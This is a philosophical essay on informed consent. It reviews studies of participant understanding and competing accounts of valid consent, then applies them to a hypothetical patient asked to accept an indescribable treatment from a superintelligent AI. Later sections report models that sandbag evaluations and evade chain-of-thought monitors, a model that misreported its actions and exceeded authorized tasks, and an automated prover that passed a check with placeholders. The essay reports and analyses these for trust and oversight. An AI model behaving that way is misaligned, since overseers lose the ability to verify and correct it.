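Only 54.9% of participants could name even one risk. Understanding everything about a trial includes understanding the hardest part, so on these figures at most about half of the people in randomized trials understood everything they had agreed to. Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in understanding over 30 years.

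The figures are rough. Results varied widely between studies, and some researchers questioned people months or years after they had consented, when they might have forgotten what they had understood. But other studies probably overestimated understanding, because they let people choose from a list of answers instead of asking them to explain the trial in their own words.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review of 14 studies, found that between 10% and 96% of participants understood randomization, depending on the study. In one study, 51% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed high knowledge when tested. In another, 18% admitted that they hadn't read the whole information letter. Institutions presume that understanding follows from adequate disclosure, as Bair (2026) observes in *Grammar of ‘understanding’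 in informed consent*, but the review's results suggest that it often doesn't.

If the standard view is right, much accepted research went ahead without valid consent. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska come close to accepting this when they call present practice "ethically questionable, if not explicitly flawed". Most researchers have reacted much more calmly. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on which facts people must understand before donating samples to a biobank. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors still didn't understand all the facts after going over them again. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude donors who didn't understand them.

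The experts' reluctance raises the question of whether a volunteer has to understand all 26 items before she can permit someone to take her blood. It doesn't refute the standard view, because researchers today may be too comfortable with volunteers' ignorance, just as doctors once concealed most things from their patients with a clear conscience.

### Why disclosure and understanding come apart

Millum and Bromwich think that she doesn't. They imagine a researcher testing a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first version, she knows about A and B, and nobody knows about C or D. She tells a volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees to take the drug. In the second version, she also knows about C but tells him exactly what she told him in the first, and he agrees again.

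His consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second. But he understands the same facts in both, so a lack of understanding can't be what makes it invalid. The difference is that in the second version the researcher chooses which known risks to let him consider. Millum and Bromwich call this fraudulent disclosure. They think it invalidates consent, as a threat does, because someone else has illegitimately taken control of the decision.

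Disclosure can be fraudulent even without bad intentions. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, discuss a 1963 experiment in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity. The researchers thought it didn't matter that the cells were cancerous, and they wanted to spare the patients needless anxiety. But if they expected the word "cancer" to alarm the patients, they had good reason to think it would affect the patients' decisions.

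On this account, a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in a way he can be expected to follow. If she explains the risks in English to a volunteer she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as much as if she had said nothing.

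The volunteer has to understand much less than this. He must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. If a patient thinks the doctor is asking about the traffic when she asks to draw his blood, his "yes" doesn't give her permission. But he can consent to an injection without understanding its risks, just as someone can lend a friend a car without knowing what the friend needs it for.

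What a patient permits also depends on how both sides understand the request. When a nurse asks to draw blood, they both assume she means a small amount from the arm. If she took two pints, she could not defend herself by pointing out that the patient had agreed to let her draw blood.

By this standard, many of the volunteers who failed the tests may have given valid consent. They needed to know that they would get an injection of an experimental drug, but not that the drug would be chosen at random.

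The account seems too lenient when a lot is at stake. Millum and Bromwich consider Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. Billy stares out of the window while the doctor explains everything properly, then skims the form and asks no questions. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, so on this account he understands enough to give valid consent, but he probably has no idea of the risks. Millum and Bromwich agree that the doctor shouldn't enrol him yet, but they say this is because she has a separate professional duty to help him decide well, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise.

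This gives the right advice about Billy, but it has the surprising implication that, because he signed, surgeons who operated anyway would neglect his interests without violating his rights over his own brain.

Defenders of the standard view would say that Billy hasn't given informed consent. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, a commentary that criticizes attempts to replace that view, states that autonomous authorization is the "basic meaning" of the term. But a definition can't explain why the volunteer who has never heard of risk C can validly consent in the first version but not in the second.

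### Whether the transaction was fair

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer focus on how the researcher and volunteer treat each other rather than on the volunteer's state of mind. They think consent can be valid without being fully autonomous if the researcher treats the volunteer fairly and the decision fits the volunteer's preferences and values.

PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, describes Miller and Wertheimer's two main examples. In one, a trial randomly assigns patients to one of two standard treatments for depression, which doctors expect to be about equally good. The investigators explain this clearly, but some patients still believe that a doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn these patients away, since they have freely chosen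 to take part and their mistake is unlikely to leave them worse off.

The other trial compares a new antidepressant with a placebo. Here the same mistake invalidates a patient's consent, because someone who thinks his doctor will choose the best treatment doesn't realize that he may get no active treatment. A patient therefore needs to understand more when he could lose more by taking part, much as the risk-relative standard requires more competence when the possible harm is greater.

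Miller and Wertheimer also consider fairness to the researcher, who needs to know when she may rely on a volunteer's agreement. It is unreasonable to make her test everyone's understanding rigorously when a study involves little risk, but fair to expect her to do more when volunteers could be seriously worse off than under ordinary care.

PRIM&R's reviewer objects that even in a safe study, people should know they are research subjects. A trial exists to produce knowledge, and its fixed rules limit how far doctors can adapt treatment to each patient. Jansen (2022), in *Two Models of Informed Consent*, raises the problem of a volunteer who has had every opportunity to learn about a trial but prefers not to, when the researcher knows she is uninformed. If the researcher shouldn't enrol her, the standard view easily explains why, but it is harder to say what would be unfair about enrolling her.

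Miller and Wertheimer have a good answer when the trial is dangerous, because they think fairness then requires the researcher to promote and test understanding, not just offer information. If the trial is safe, they would probably let her join, which doesn't seem a bad result. Jansen would use different models for research and ordinary care. In ordinary care, it may be enough that the patient has access to the relevant information, even if she pays no attention to it.

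### A good enough position to decide

Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) describes a medic and a patient who share no language. The patient is a refugee trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire. The medic can pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of causing paralysis. He can wait for engineers to arrive and do it safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. Or he can prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot.

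The medic uses gestures to show that he could move the refugee, but he can't explain the risk of paralysis or the other options. The refugee gives a thumbs-up.

The medic hasn't threatened or deceived anyone, and he has explained as much as he can. The refugee knows what being moved is and has agreed to it, so Millum and Bromwich's conditions seem to be met. But Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic has to do what is best for the refugee and can't use the thumbs-up to justify his choice.

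Dougherty explains this with his Absolute Position Principle. If the person asking for consent knows that someone agreed because she wasn't in a good enough position to decide, he can't use her agreement to justify what he does to her. What counts as good enough doesn't depend on how much he could have done to help her. Dougherty thinks the right standard balances our need for protection from other people against our need to be able to let them do valuable things to us.

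A second principle covers failures to help. If someone has a duty to help a person decide, and she agrees because he neglected that duty, he can't rely on her agreement. This explains the case of the researcher who kept quiet about risk C. It also covers ordinary carelessness. Dougherty thinks Millum and Bromwich's talk of control doesn't fit such cases. A researcher who stops handing out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them isn't controlling anyone, but the volunteers still have grounds to complain.

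The principles don't require anyone to understand everything. Someone who ignores a reasonable explanation is responsible for her ignorance, at least about some facts. Someone who tries and fails to understand a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it could be. For example, she might know that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects without grasping what they are. But she can't take responsibility for a major risk if she doesn't know it exists or has no idea of its size.

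Dougherty would therefore interpret the figures on research volunteers differently depending on what the volunteers failed to understand. A patient who didn't understand randomization may have given valid consent, while one who didn't know that the drug could damage her heart probably didn't.

In online comments on the article, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar (2021) asks what makes a position good enough. He argues that it is circular to say that the person needs a reasonable amount of information, and that appealing to good results would make her rights depend on consequences. Dougherty can answer that his standard rests on what consent is for, but he doesn't say exactly where the balance lies. He suggests finding out by asking what people would need to know in cases like the refugee's, where explanation is impossible. This method relies heavily on intuition, although the other accounts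 also need judgments about which facts are relevant or which terms are fair.

Kershnar also objects that if a third party tells the patient everything, it shouldn't matter whether her doctor did. Dougherty can accept this, because on his view the doctor's silence invalidates her consent only if it explains why she gave it, and it can't explain that if she already knew the facts.

### Four verdicts on Maya's consent

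None of these writers discusses an offer like Maya's, so the table extends their accounts to her case. It assumes that she is competent and that the AI has told her what it can.

| Account | What Maya must grasp | What the AI must disclose | What the indescribable effects do to her consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | The facts that matter to her decision, including what the effects are | Whatever she needs to know and doesn't know already | Make it invalid |
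| Millum and Bromwich | That she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting | What it knows that is relevant and that she would expect to hear, as far as words allow | Leave it valid if they are side effects, but narrow it if changing her mind is part of the act |
| Miller and Wertheimer | More as the possible disadvantage grows | Enough to give her a fair chance to decide | Leave it valid only if the treatment's risks and benefits are favourable enough |
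| Dougherty | The major risks, benefits and alternatives, at least in rough size | Whatever it can reasonably tell her to help her decide | Make it invalid unless she knows their rough size |

Defenders of the standard view could avoid the first verdict by requiring Maya to understand only what she is able to understand. Millum and Bromwich consider a similar proposal and reject it. Suppose the volunteer's friend has read an unpublished study that mentions risk C. The volunteer could have learned about C from his friend, so the proposal would make his consent invalid just because they never discussed it. Another fault is that the proposal would again require less of Maya when the AI can explain less.

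On Millum and Bromwich's account, Maya's case falls between their two versions of the drug trial. The AI knows about the effects, as the researcher knew about C, but it isn't hiding them. Bromwich and Millum discuss a researcher who signs a well-paid contract not to reveal a drug's risks and then tells volunteers that she can't discuss them. They think she should never have signed the contract. A similar complaint would apply to the AI if it chose this treatment when it could have designed an equally good one with effects it could describe. If there was no such treatment, the AI's inability to explain the effects is not a way of controlling Maya.

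It is less clear what Maya would be permitting. If the treatment attacks her disease and the changes to her mind are side effects, she can consent to the treatment without understanding those changes. But if altering her mind is part of what the AI would do to her, her permission covers only the changes that she and the AI both understand the request to include.

In one of Dougherty's examples of this limit, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can reasonably complain that they hadn't agreed to that kind of surprise. Similarly, Maya might have been thinking of altered moods and tastes when she agreed, not of becoming indifferent to her children.

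A narrower permission would help if the AI could leave out the effects Maya hadn't permitted. If the effects all come together, the AI can't give her the treatment without exceeding her permission. She can't easily widen that permission either. In another of Dougherty's examples, a patient wrongly insists that his doctor is planning a camera examination, not a biopsy, but says he consents to either. His consent covers the biopsy because he can imagine both procedures, whereas Maya can't imagine the effects she would have to include.

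Miller and Wertheimer's verdict depends on how favourable the offer is. In their first depression trial, misunderstanding was tolerable because other people had already judged the two treatments about equally good. No human can make a similar judgment about Maya's treatment. Her offer might be very favourable, but neither she nor an ethics committee would have any way to know it.

Dougherty's account is the most convincing of the four. It explains what is wrong with relying on the refugee's thumbs-up, and it doesn't require the detailed understanding that few patients ever have. It also explains an oddity in the proposer's foreseeability standard, under which Maya might be competent to accept the treatment from an ignorant human researcher but not from the AI. Dougherty's principle limits what someone may do with a person's agreement when he knows she is badly placed to decide. Only the AI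 knows how much Maya is missing, so only the AI would be relying on an agreement it knows is defective.

If Maya's consent is invalid, however, Dougherty's solution for the refugee doesn't work well for her. The medic can act in the refugee's best interests because he understands the three options. Only the AI understands Maya's options, so acting in her best interests would mean letting the AI decide for her.

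The AI might be able to avoid this by telling her the size of the risk without describing the outcome. Suppose it says she has a 1% chance of surviving in a state she would now consider worse than death. She could understand that, and it would help her decide. On the earlier scale, where five good years are worth 1 and dying sooner is worth 0, accepting is better for her unless surviving in that state is worth less than −79. She still would not know what the state was like, but on Dougherty's account she might know enough to accept the risk.

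This would work only if Maya's current values could be used to judge the effects. If human concepts fit the effects too badly for that, there may be no true answer about how bad they would be for her. Even if there is one, she would have to take the AI's word for it.

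## Consent that rests on trust in an expert

Patients who agree to heart surgery usually have to rely on the surgeon's estimate of the risk because they can't check it themselves, and few people think this makes their consent invalid. If Maya could rely on the AI in the same way, she could accept its estimate of how likely the indescribable effects are to harm her. On Dougherty's account, that might be enough for valid consent.

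### Why it can be rational to depend on others

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer, although he has no evidence of his own for it. He thinks the belief is rational because he has good reasons to think that researchers have done the work needed to find out, and so have good reasons for it themselves.

On Hardwig's view, a layperson can rationally believe what an expert tells her even if she could never do the expert's work, judge its quality or follow its results. Otherwise, the more a society discovered, the less rational its members would become, since each could check a smaller share of what they believed. A layperson who insists on making up her own mind about everything will mostly hold cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors,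 none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

Hardwig asks whether someone can know a thing she doesn't understand. If an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he may have excellent grounds for believing it even if he has no idea what a quark is. Maya might likewise have good grounds for believing that the treatment's effects are harmless, even if she has no idea what they are. Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Nothing in his argument requires the expert to be human, so Maya's chain could end with the AI.

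But Hardwig explains when to believe an expert, not when to let one act. A patient can believe everything her surgeon says about an amputation and still refuse it because she doesn't want to live without her leg. She gets the facts from him and decides by her own values. Maya can't divide the work this way, because she would have to rely on the AI to tell her both what will happen and whether she, as she is now, would mind.

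### Trust in place of information

Many research volunteers already consent mainly on trust. *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* reports that many donors signed the consent form without reading the information, because they trusted the researcher and assumed ethical guidelines would protect them. In *Exploring the Decision-Making Process of People Living with HIV*, some participants joined a drug trial on the spot. They felt well informed after talking to a researcher, although the consent forms were unintelligible. Some of the Sri Lankan volunteers in *All you Need is Trust?* said they had agreed to genomic research knowing they didn't fully understand it.

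Kongsholm and Kappel (2017) argue in *Is Consent Based on Trust Morally Inferior to Consent Based on Information?* that it is not. They consider four values that valid consent should protect (autonomy, voluntariness, freedom from manipulation and freedom from exploitation) and conclude that consent based on trust protects them no less well. A volunteer who studies all the information provided still has to trust that it is true, which lends their view some support. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2017) agrees that consent based on trust need not be inferior, but doubts that it is a separate kind from consent based on information, because researchers who plan carefully and explain their plans also show that they deserve trust.

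The placenta donors could have read the form. For Maya, trust would have to replace information that nobody can give her.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that informed consent matters because it gives patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, not because it secures their autonomy. Patients don't need every detail for this. They need to be able to ask for more information until they are satisfied, which lets them check for deception, and to withdraw, which lets them check for coercion. A donor who signs a consent form without reading it has both options and has decided that she knows enough.

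Maya can ask as many questions as she likes, but nobody can tell her how the treatment will affect her mind. She also can't withdraw her consent after the treatment. O'Neill accepts that some consent is irrevocable, such as consent to having an appendix removed, but an appendix patient can at least keep asking questions and getting answers.

O'Neill also argues that consent doesn't automatically extend to consequences the person is unaware of. At Alder Hey, an English hospital, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks they were right as a matter of logic, even though organs consist of tissue. On this view, Maya's trust in the AI would not by itself mean that she had permitted the effects. Millum and Bromwich's account might similarly limit her permission to the changes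 she had in mind.

Consent is also only part of what justifies a treatment. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Trust, accountability and transparency*, explain that consent waives particular norms for particular purposes, while other standards stay in force. This helps explain why the placenta donors could safely read so little. Other people had approved the study and would object if the researchers broke the rules.

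### Trusting and having reason to trust

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or system someone trusts. Maya might therefore trust a treacherous AI or distrust a loyal one. Whether her reliance is reasonable depends on whether she has good evidence that the AI is trustworthy, and a strong feeling of trust is not much evidence.

Burgess (2025), in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational*, describes research on how much effort people put into a decision about consent. They settle this largely before any conscious thought, based on how important the decision seems and how trustworthy the people and the setting appear. Burgess wants consent to emphasise trustworthiness over comprehension, but it is easy to appear trustworthy without being so. *Knowledge Isn't Power* cites an experiment in which people followed a robot that took a wrong turn during an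 evacuation, and another in which people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script suited to their culture. Neither robot had earned this compliance by being reliable. A superintelligence could presumably gain compliance much more effectively, whether or not it was trustworthy.

Asking politely for consent can also create trust. *Proxies of Trustworthiness* lists informed consent among the ways researchers commonly try to show that they are trustworthy. If Maya trusted the AI because it asked for her consent so scrupulously, and consented because she trusted it, neither her trust nor her consent would give her any evidence about the treatment.

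Patients can hardly match their trust in medical AI to its accuracy if nobody tells them how accurate it is. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) discuss software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, often where no radiologist is available. In an early evaluation, it scored 0.84 on a measure of how well it distinguished patients with the disease from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Brown and Yamoah say that patients don't learn the software's error rate, or even that software has read their X-ray. They also know of no systematic study of how patients across sub-Saharan Africa understand such systems.

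### What makes it reasonable to rely on a surgeon

A patient who can't judge surgery can still have good evidence about her surgeon. Others can check his record and training. His incentives roughly match her interests, rival surgeons can expose his errors, and she can sue him if he is negligent. His record and training are mainly evidence that he knows what he is doing. The other three help her judge whether he is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues, which are among the grounds Hardwig recognizes for refusing to defer to an expert.

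Maya's AI could have an excellent record on survival, but not on the indescribable effects, because nobody could count them. People must also be able to correct mistakes in a record. For example, on 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its model GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. Nobody could find a similar mistake in a record of indescribable effects.

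Other surgeons know what a surgeon's training involves because they went through it. Engineers can examine the data and methods they used to train an AI, but this doesn't tell them what it learned. *Automation Without Understanding* describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by turning the sums into rotations around a circle. The researchers worked this out because they already knew the mathematics. Systems like Maya's AI would be vastly larger, and if they used concepts no human has, inspectors would not recognize those concepts. This second support therefore mostly fails.

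Incentives give people some reason to trust a human expert, but that reason applies only partly to an AI. A surgeon wants to keep his reputation and avoid lawsuits, although one who is paid for each operation may recommend too many. Maya can find out whether the AI's owner profits from her treatment, just as a bank's client can find out whether the bank profits from its advice. But the AI might pursue goals its owner never intended, and neither Maya nor the owner could rule this out by looking at the accounts.

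A patient needs rival experts more than the surgeon's colleagues do. Hardwig notes that bias does less damage among equals, because they can test each other's arguments and will catch a cheat. Maya cannot test her surgeon's arguments, but another surgeon can look at her scan and tell her that she doesn't need an operation. No human can check the AI's forecast of her future mind in this way. A second AI might provide that protection, but only if it was independent of the first.

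Liability is the easiest support to rebuild. Brown and Yamoah point out that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so when no clinician reviews an AI's output, it is unclear who is responsible and the patient has no recourse. A legislature could fix this by making the AI's owner pay for any harm. That would help Maya's family if she died, but not if she survived with a harm that no court could recognize.

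### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Someone might answer that an AI which has been right about everything people could check is probably right about the rest. Such a record could include difficult mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, nine mathematicians verified the argument and published their account the same day. Suppose Maya's AI had thousands of successes like this and no failures.

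How much this would help depends on what else could explain the record. Suppose Maya starts with the probabilities in the middle column below. They are invented, but the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

| What the AI might be like | Before the record | After a long, perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on every task | 60% | 86% |
| Reliable only where people can check | 10% | 14% |
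| Unreliable on every task | 30% | Almost 0% |

The record almost rules out an AI that is unreliable everywhere. But an AI that is reliable everywhere and one that is reliable only where people can check it would produce exactly the same record, so she can't use it to tell them apart. The first is still six times as likely as the second, as it was at the start. After a million more successes, she would still be only 86% confident that the AI is reliable everywhere. To become more confident, she needs evidence that the AI behaves the same way whether or not people can check it.

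Suppose an AI of the second kind would always leave its surviving patients in a terrible state and one of the first kind never would. Even after the perfect record, refusing would be better for Maya if that state was worth less than about −5.2 on the earlier scale, where five good years are worth 1 and an early death is worth 0.

An AI could be reliable only on tasks that people can check, even if it had no intention to deceive. People train a system partly by rewarding good results, and they can reward only results they can judge, so its mistakes on other tasks might go uncorrected. One attempt to put the proof about Erdős's conjecture into a form that a computer could verify went wrong in a similar way. The automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. People discovered this because they could read the mathematics.

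Alternatively, the AI may know when nobody can check its work and take advantage of this. Surgeons could do the same while their patients are unconscious, but other people are in the operating theatre, and we have long experience of what people do when they think nobody is watching. To get similar evidence about an AI, testers could give it tasks that only seem uncheckable and secretly check them. They could also read its reasoning for signs that it behaves differently when it thinks nobody can check, or compare what it says it did with what it actually did.

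### What current systems show

Recent evidence suggests that these methods work but can't yet provide the assurance Maya needs. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information.

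When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. This matters for the argument from a good record because a model can make its test results misleading even while people are reading its reasoning.

However, OpenAI found this mostly by telling the model to evade monitoring, which doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. The company found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within authorized limits. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. A system can therefore behave better on the whole while becoming harder to check. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, so outsiders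 must also trust the company.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking.

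The testers caught this, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of it, which is some evidence that its checks work and that it will act on them even to its own disadvantage. But the testers could catch a false report only because they had another way to find out what the model had done. The case also shows that trust in one version of an AI doesn't automatically carry over to the next, whereas a surgeon's 20-year record belongs to the same person who will operate.

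Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for later versions and train it by rewarding correct behaviour. This training could make the model honest in general, or only where its trainers can recognize dishonesty. OpenAI said in an earlier report, quoted by Engadget, that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

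None of these models is a superintelligence, and a future AI might be much easier to trust. But at present, nobody could show Maya that an AI behaves the same way on tasks people can check as on tasks they can't.

### Whether trusting the AI is a surrender

Critics may say that consent based on this much trust is surrender, because Maya would be telling the AI to do whatever it thought best with her mind. Hardwig's argument strengthens this objection. He holds that a layperson can't rationally refuse to accept the views of someone she acknowledges as an expert, unless she has grounds to suspect bias or bad faith. If the AI were the greatest expert on everything, including what was good for Maya, there would be almost nothing she could rationally disagree with it about.

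On one view, people can competently choose whom to rely on, even in matters they don't understand. Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, defends a view of this kind by comparing consent to delegation. Dougherty argued that a person needs to understand both the act and the context of her decision. Martin thinks either can be enough, and that trustworthiness can be enough too. For example, a woman who moves abroad might authorize her brother to sell her house. The sale binds her even if she doesn't know the buyer or the price, because she had reason to trust him with it.

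If Martin is right, the relevant information for Maya would be mostly about the AI rather than the effects. She would have to understand its record, who owns it, how people have tested it and what nobody has been able to test. An interviewer could assess the usual four abilities using this information, and she would probably do well. She would also still be using her own judgment. If she learned that the AI had lied about earlier patients' deaths, she would have a reason to refuse that she could fully understand.

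But the house sale is a favourable example. The woman has known her brother for years and has often found out afterwards how he acted in her absence. She is handing over one house, and she knows what a house is and roughly what hers is worth. She could ask her sister instead, or change her mind before the sale. If he cheats her, she can discover it and take him to court.

Trust in an expert can support a person's consent when she has evidence that she probably wouldn't have if the expert were untrustworthy, and when that evidence is relevant to the kind of task she is handing over. She should also be able to turn to someone else or stop relying on the expert if things go badly, and the harder this is, the stronger her evidence needs to be. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, can't stop relying on her surgeon halfway through, but she had strong evidence about him beforehand and could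 have chosen another.

By this standard, people could competently rely on an AI for many things, including drug doses and diagnoses that others can later confirm. Maya could take its word that the treatment would probably keep her alive, if earlier patients had survived as often as it predicted. But she has no comparable evidence about what the treatment would do to her mind, she could not undo the treatment, and she has no second adviser to ask. She might still decide to take the risk, but she could not judge how large it was from the AI's perfect record elsewhere.

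## Simplified disclosure

The AI could give Maya a summary of the treatment that she can understand and let her decide for herself, instead of asking her to rely on its judgment. She would still have to trust that the summary was accurate, but every patient relies on a summary, since no surgeon explains everything they know about an operation.

### When a summary is good enough

A summary is adequate for a person if she would choose the same option after hearing it as she would with full information. A leaflet about appendix surgery can leave out trivial details, but it fails this test if it leaves out a risk that would have made the patient refuse, even if every sentence is true.

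Simple arithmetic shows how much error a summary can contain and still be acceptable. Suppose that, with full information, a patient with a bad knee would value surgery at 70 out of 100 and physiotherapy at 55. Given only a summary, she would value both somewhat differently. Let e be the size of the larger difference.

If e is 5, surgery will seem worth at least 65 and physiotherapy at most 60, so she will still choose surgery. If e is 10, surgery could seem worth only 60 and physiotherapy 65, so she might choose physiotherapy. In general, the summary can lower the apparent value of her best option by at most e and raise that of another by at most e, which shrinks the lead by at most 2e. The summary therefore won't change her choice if her best option leads the next by more than 2e. Here the lead is 15, which is more than 2e when e is 5 but less than 2e when e is 10.

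When the lead is smaller than 2e, she may still choose correctly, for example because the summary overstates the value of both options equally. If she chooses wrongly, her option can be at most 2e worse for her than the best one, so her loss is small when e is small. However, she can't work out e from the summary and has to learn it from someone who knows what the summary leaves out.

Believing that a summary passes the test doesn't entitle a doctor to hide information, as the Brooklyn cancer-cell experiment showed. She should answer a patient's questions even if she is sure the answers won't change the patient's mind.

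### Trials of shorter and plainer forms

Researchers have mostly measured what people understand, rather than whether they would choose differently with more information. These measurements are still useful because someone who has missed a major risk can easily misjudge an option.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues randomly gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same trial of a stroke-prevention drug. One was a long form that a drug company had used in a real study. The other two had simpler words, shorter sentences and tables. The participants imagined they were deciding whether to join, then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

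| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Said they were likely to join | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

People who read the medium form understood significantly more than either of the other groups. Shortening the form further lost most of that gain, and readers of the short form understood about as much as readers of the long form, which was five times its length. Nearly everyone felt well informed, including readers of the long form, but fewer than a third of those readers could name the most common risk. A patient's feeling of being well informed is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

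The last row comes closest to testing adequacy. More readers of the long form said they would join, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even identical percentages would not show that the forms were interchangeable, because some people might have switched from yes to no and others from no to yes. A direct test would be to record people's choices after a summary, take them through the full facts and ask them again.

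Shorter forms have helped less when people were making real decisions. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, compared a 5,927-word form with a 1,821-word one at 154 sites of an HIV treatment trial. Among the 4,229 participants, 82% of those given the standard form and 80.2% of those given the concise one understood that the timing of their treatment would be assigned at random. Overall understanding did not differ significantly either. The concise form was only about one school grade easier to read, and staff at nearly half the sites typically spent an hour or more explaining the trial, which may have made up for any difference between the forms.

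*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) pooled earlier trials and found that improved forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of an improved form would do better than about 96% of people who read an ordinary one. But in the studies with real decisions, the gain was only 0.57 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

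The way a form presents numbers can matter as much as its length. In one online study of thousands of parents, 49% understood the risks and benefits when they read them as text, 45% when they saw a table, and 67% when they saw pictographs, which show numbers as small pictures.

### Talking it through

Conversation also helps. Cancer patients who received a call from an oncology nurse to discuss a trial scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for patients who got no call. Nishimura and colleagues found that three of the six extended discussions they reviewed significantly improved understanding. The pooled gain is 0.53 standard deviations in their abstract but 1.03 in their results section, so its size is uncertain, though both figures are clearly above zero.

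In teach-back, the patient repeats the information in her own words and the clinician corrects any mistakes. This catches misunderstandings that neither of them would otherwise notice. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all three discussion interventions that used teach-back or a quiz with feedback improved comprehension. In an older trial, elderly volunteers who repeated a quiz until they got it right, up to three times, scored 89%, against 69% for the others. Three interventions are limited evidence, and doctors seem to use teach-back rarely. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that only 17% of the medical residents in a 2021 survey routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

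Repeating a fact is also easier than using it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, people answered about 90% of the factual questions about a study correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. On the one question that required an inference, only about 35% of each group were right. A patient may likewise be able to say that a drug weakens the immune system but not realize that she should avoid her grandson while he has chickenpox.

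### Language models as summarizers

A language model can rewrite a consent form in seconds. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert et al., 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in consent and found that rewriting usually lowered the reading grade level by 10% to 47%. In one exception, AI-written leaflets about pain medicines were harder to read than the originals and more positive in tone. Many of these studies used models now several generations old, so newer models may well write more plainly.

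It is harder to preserve a consent form's meaning than to shorten its sentences. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to simplify liver surgery forms from seven Korean hospitals. Sentences became much shorter, but liver surgeons who didn't know which version they were reading gave the simplified descriptions of risk a lower average score (1.92, compared with 2.29 for the originals). The model had generally kept the list of complications but dropped details about how serious they could be and how doctors would manage them. A patient who learns that liver failure is possible, but not when it is likely, could badly misjudge the operation.

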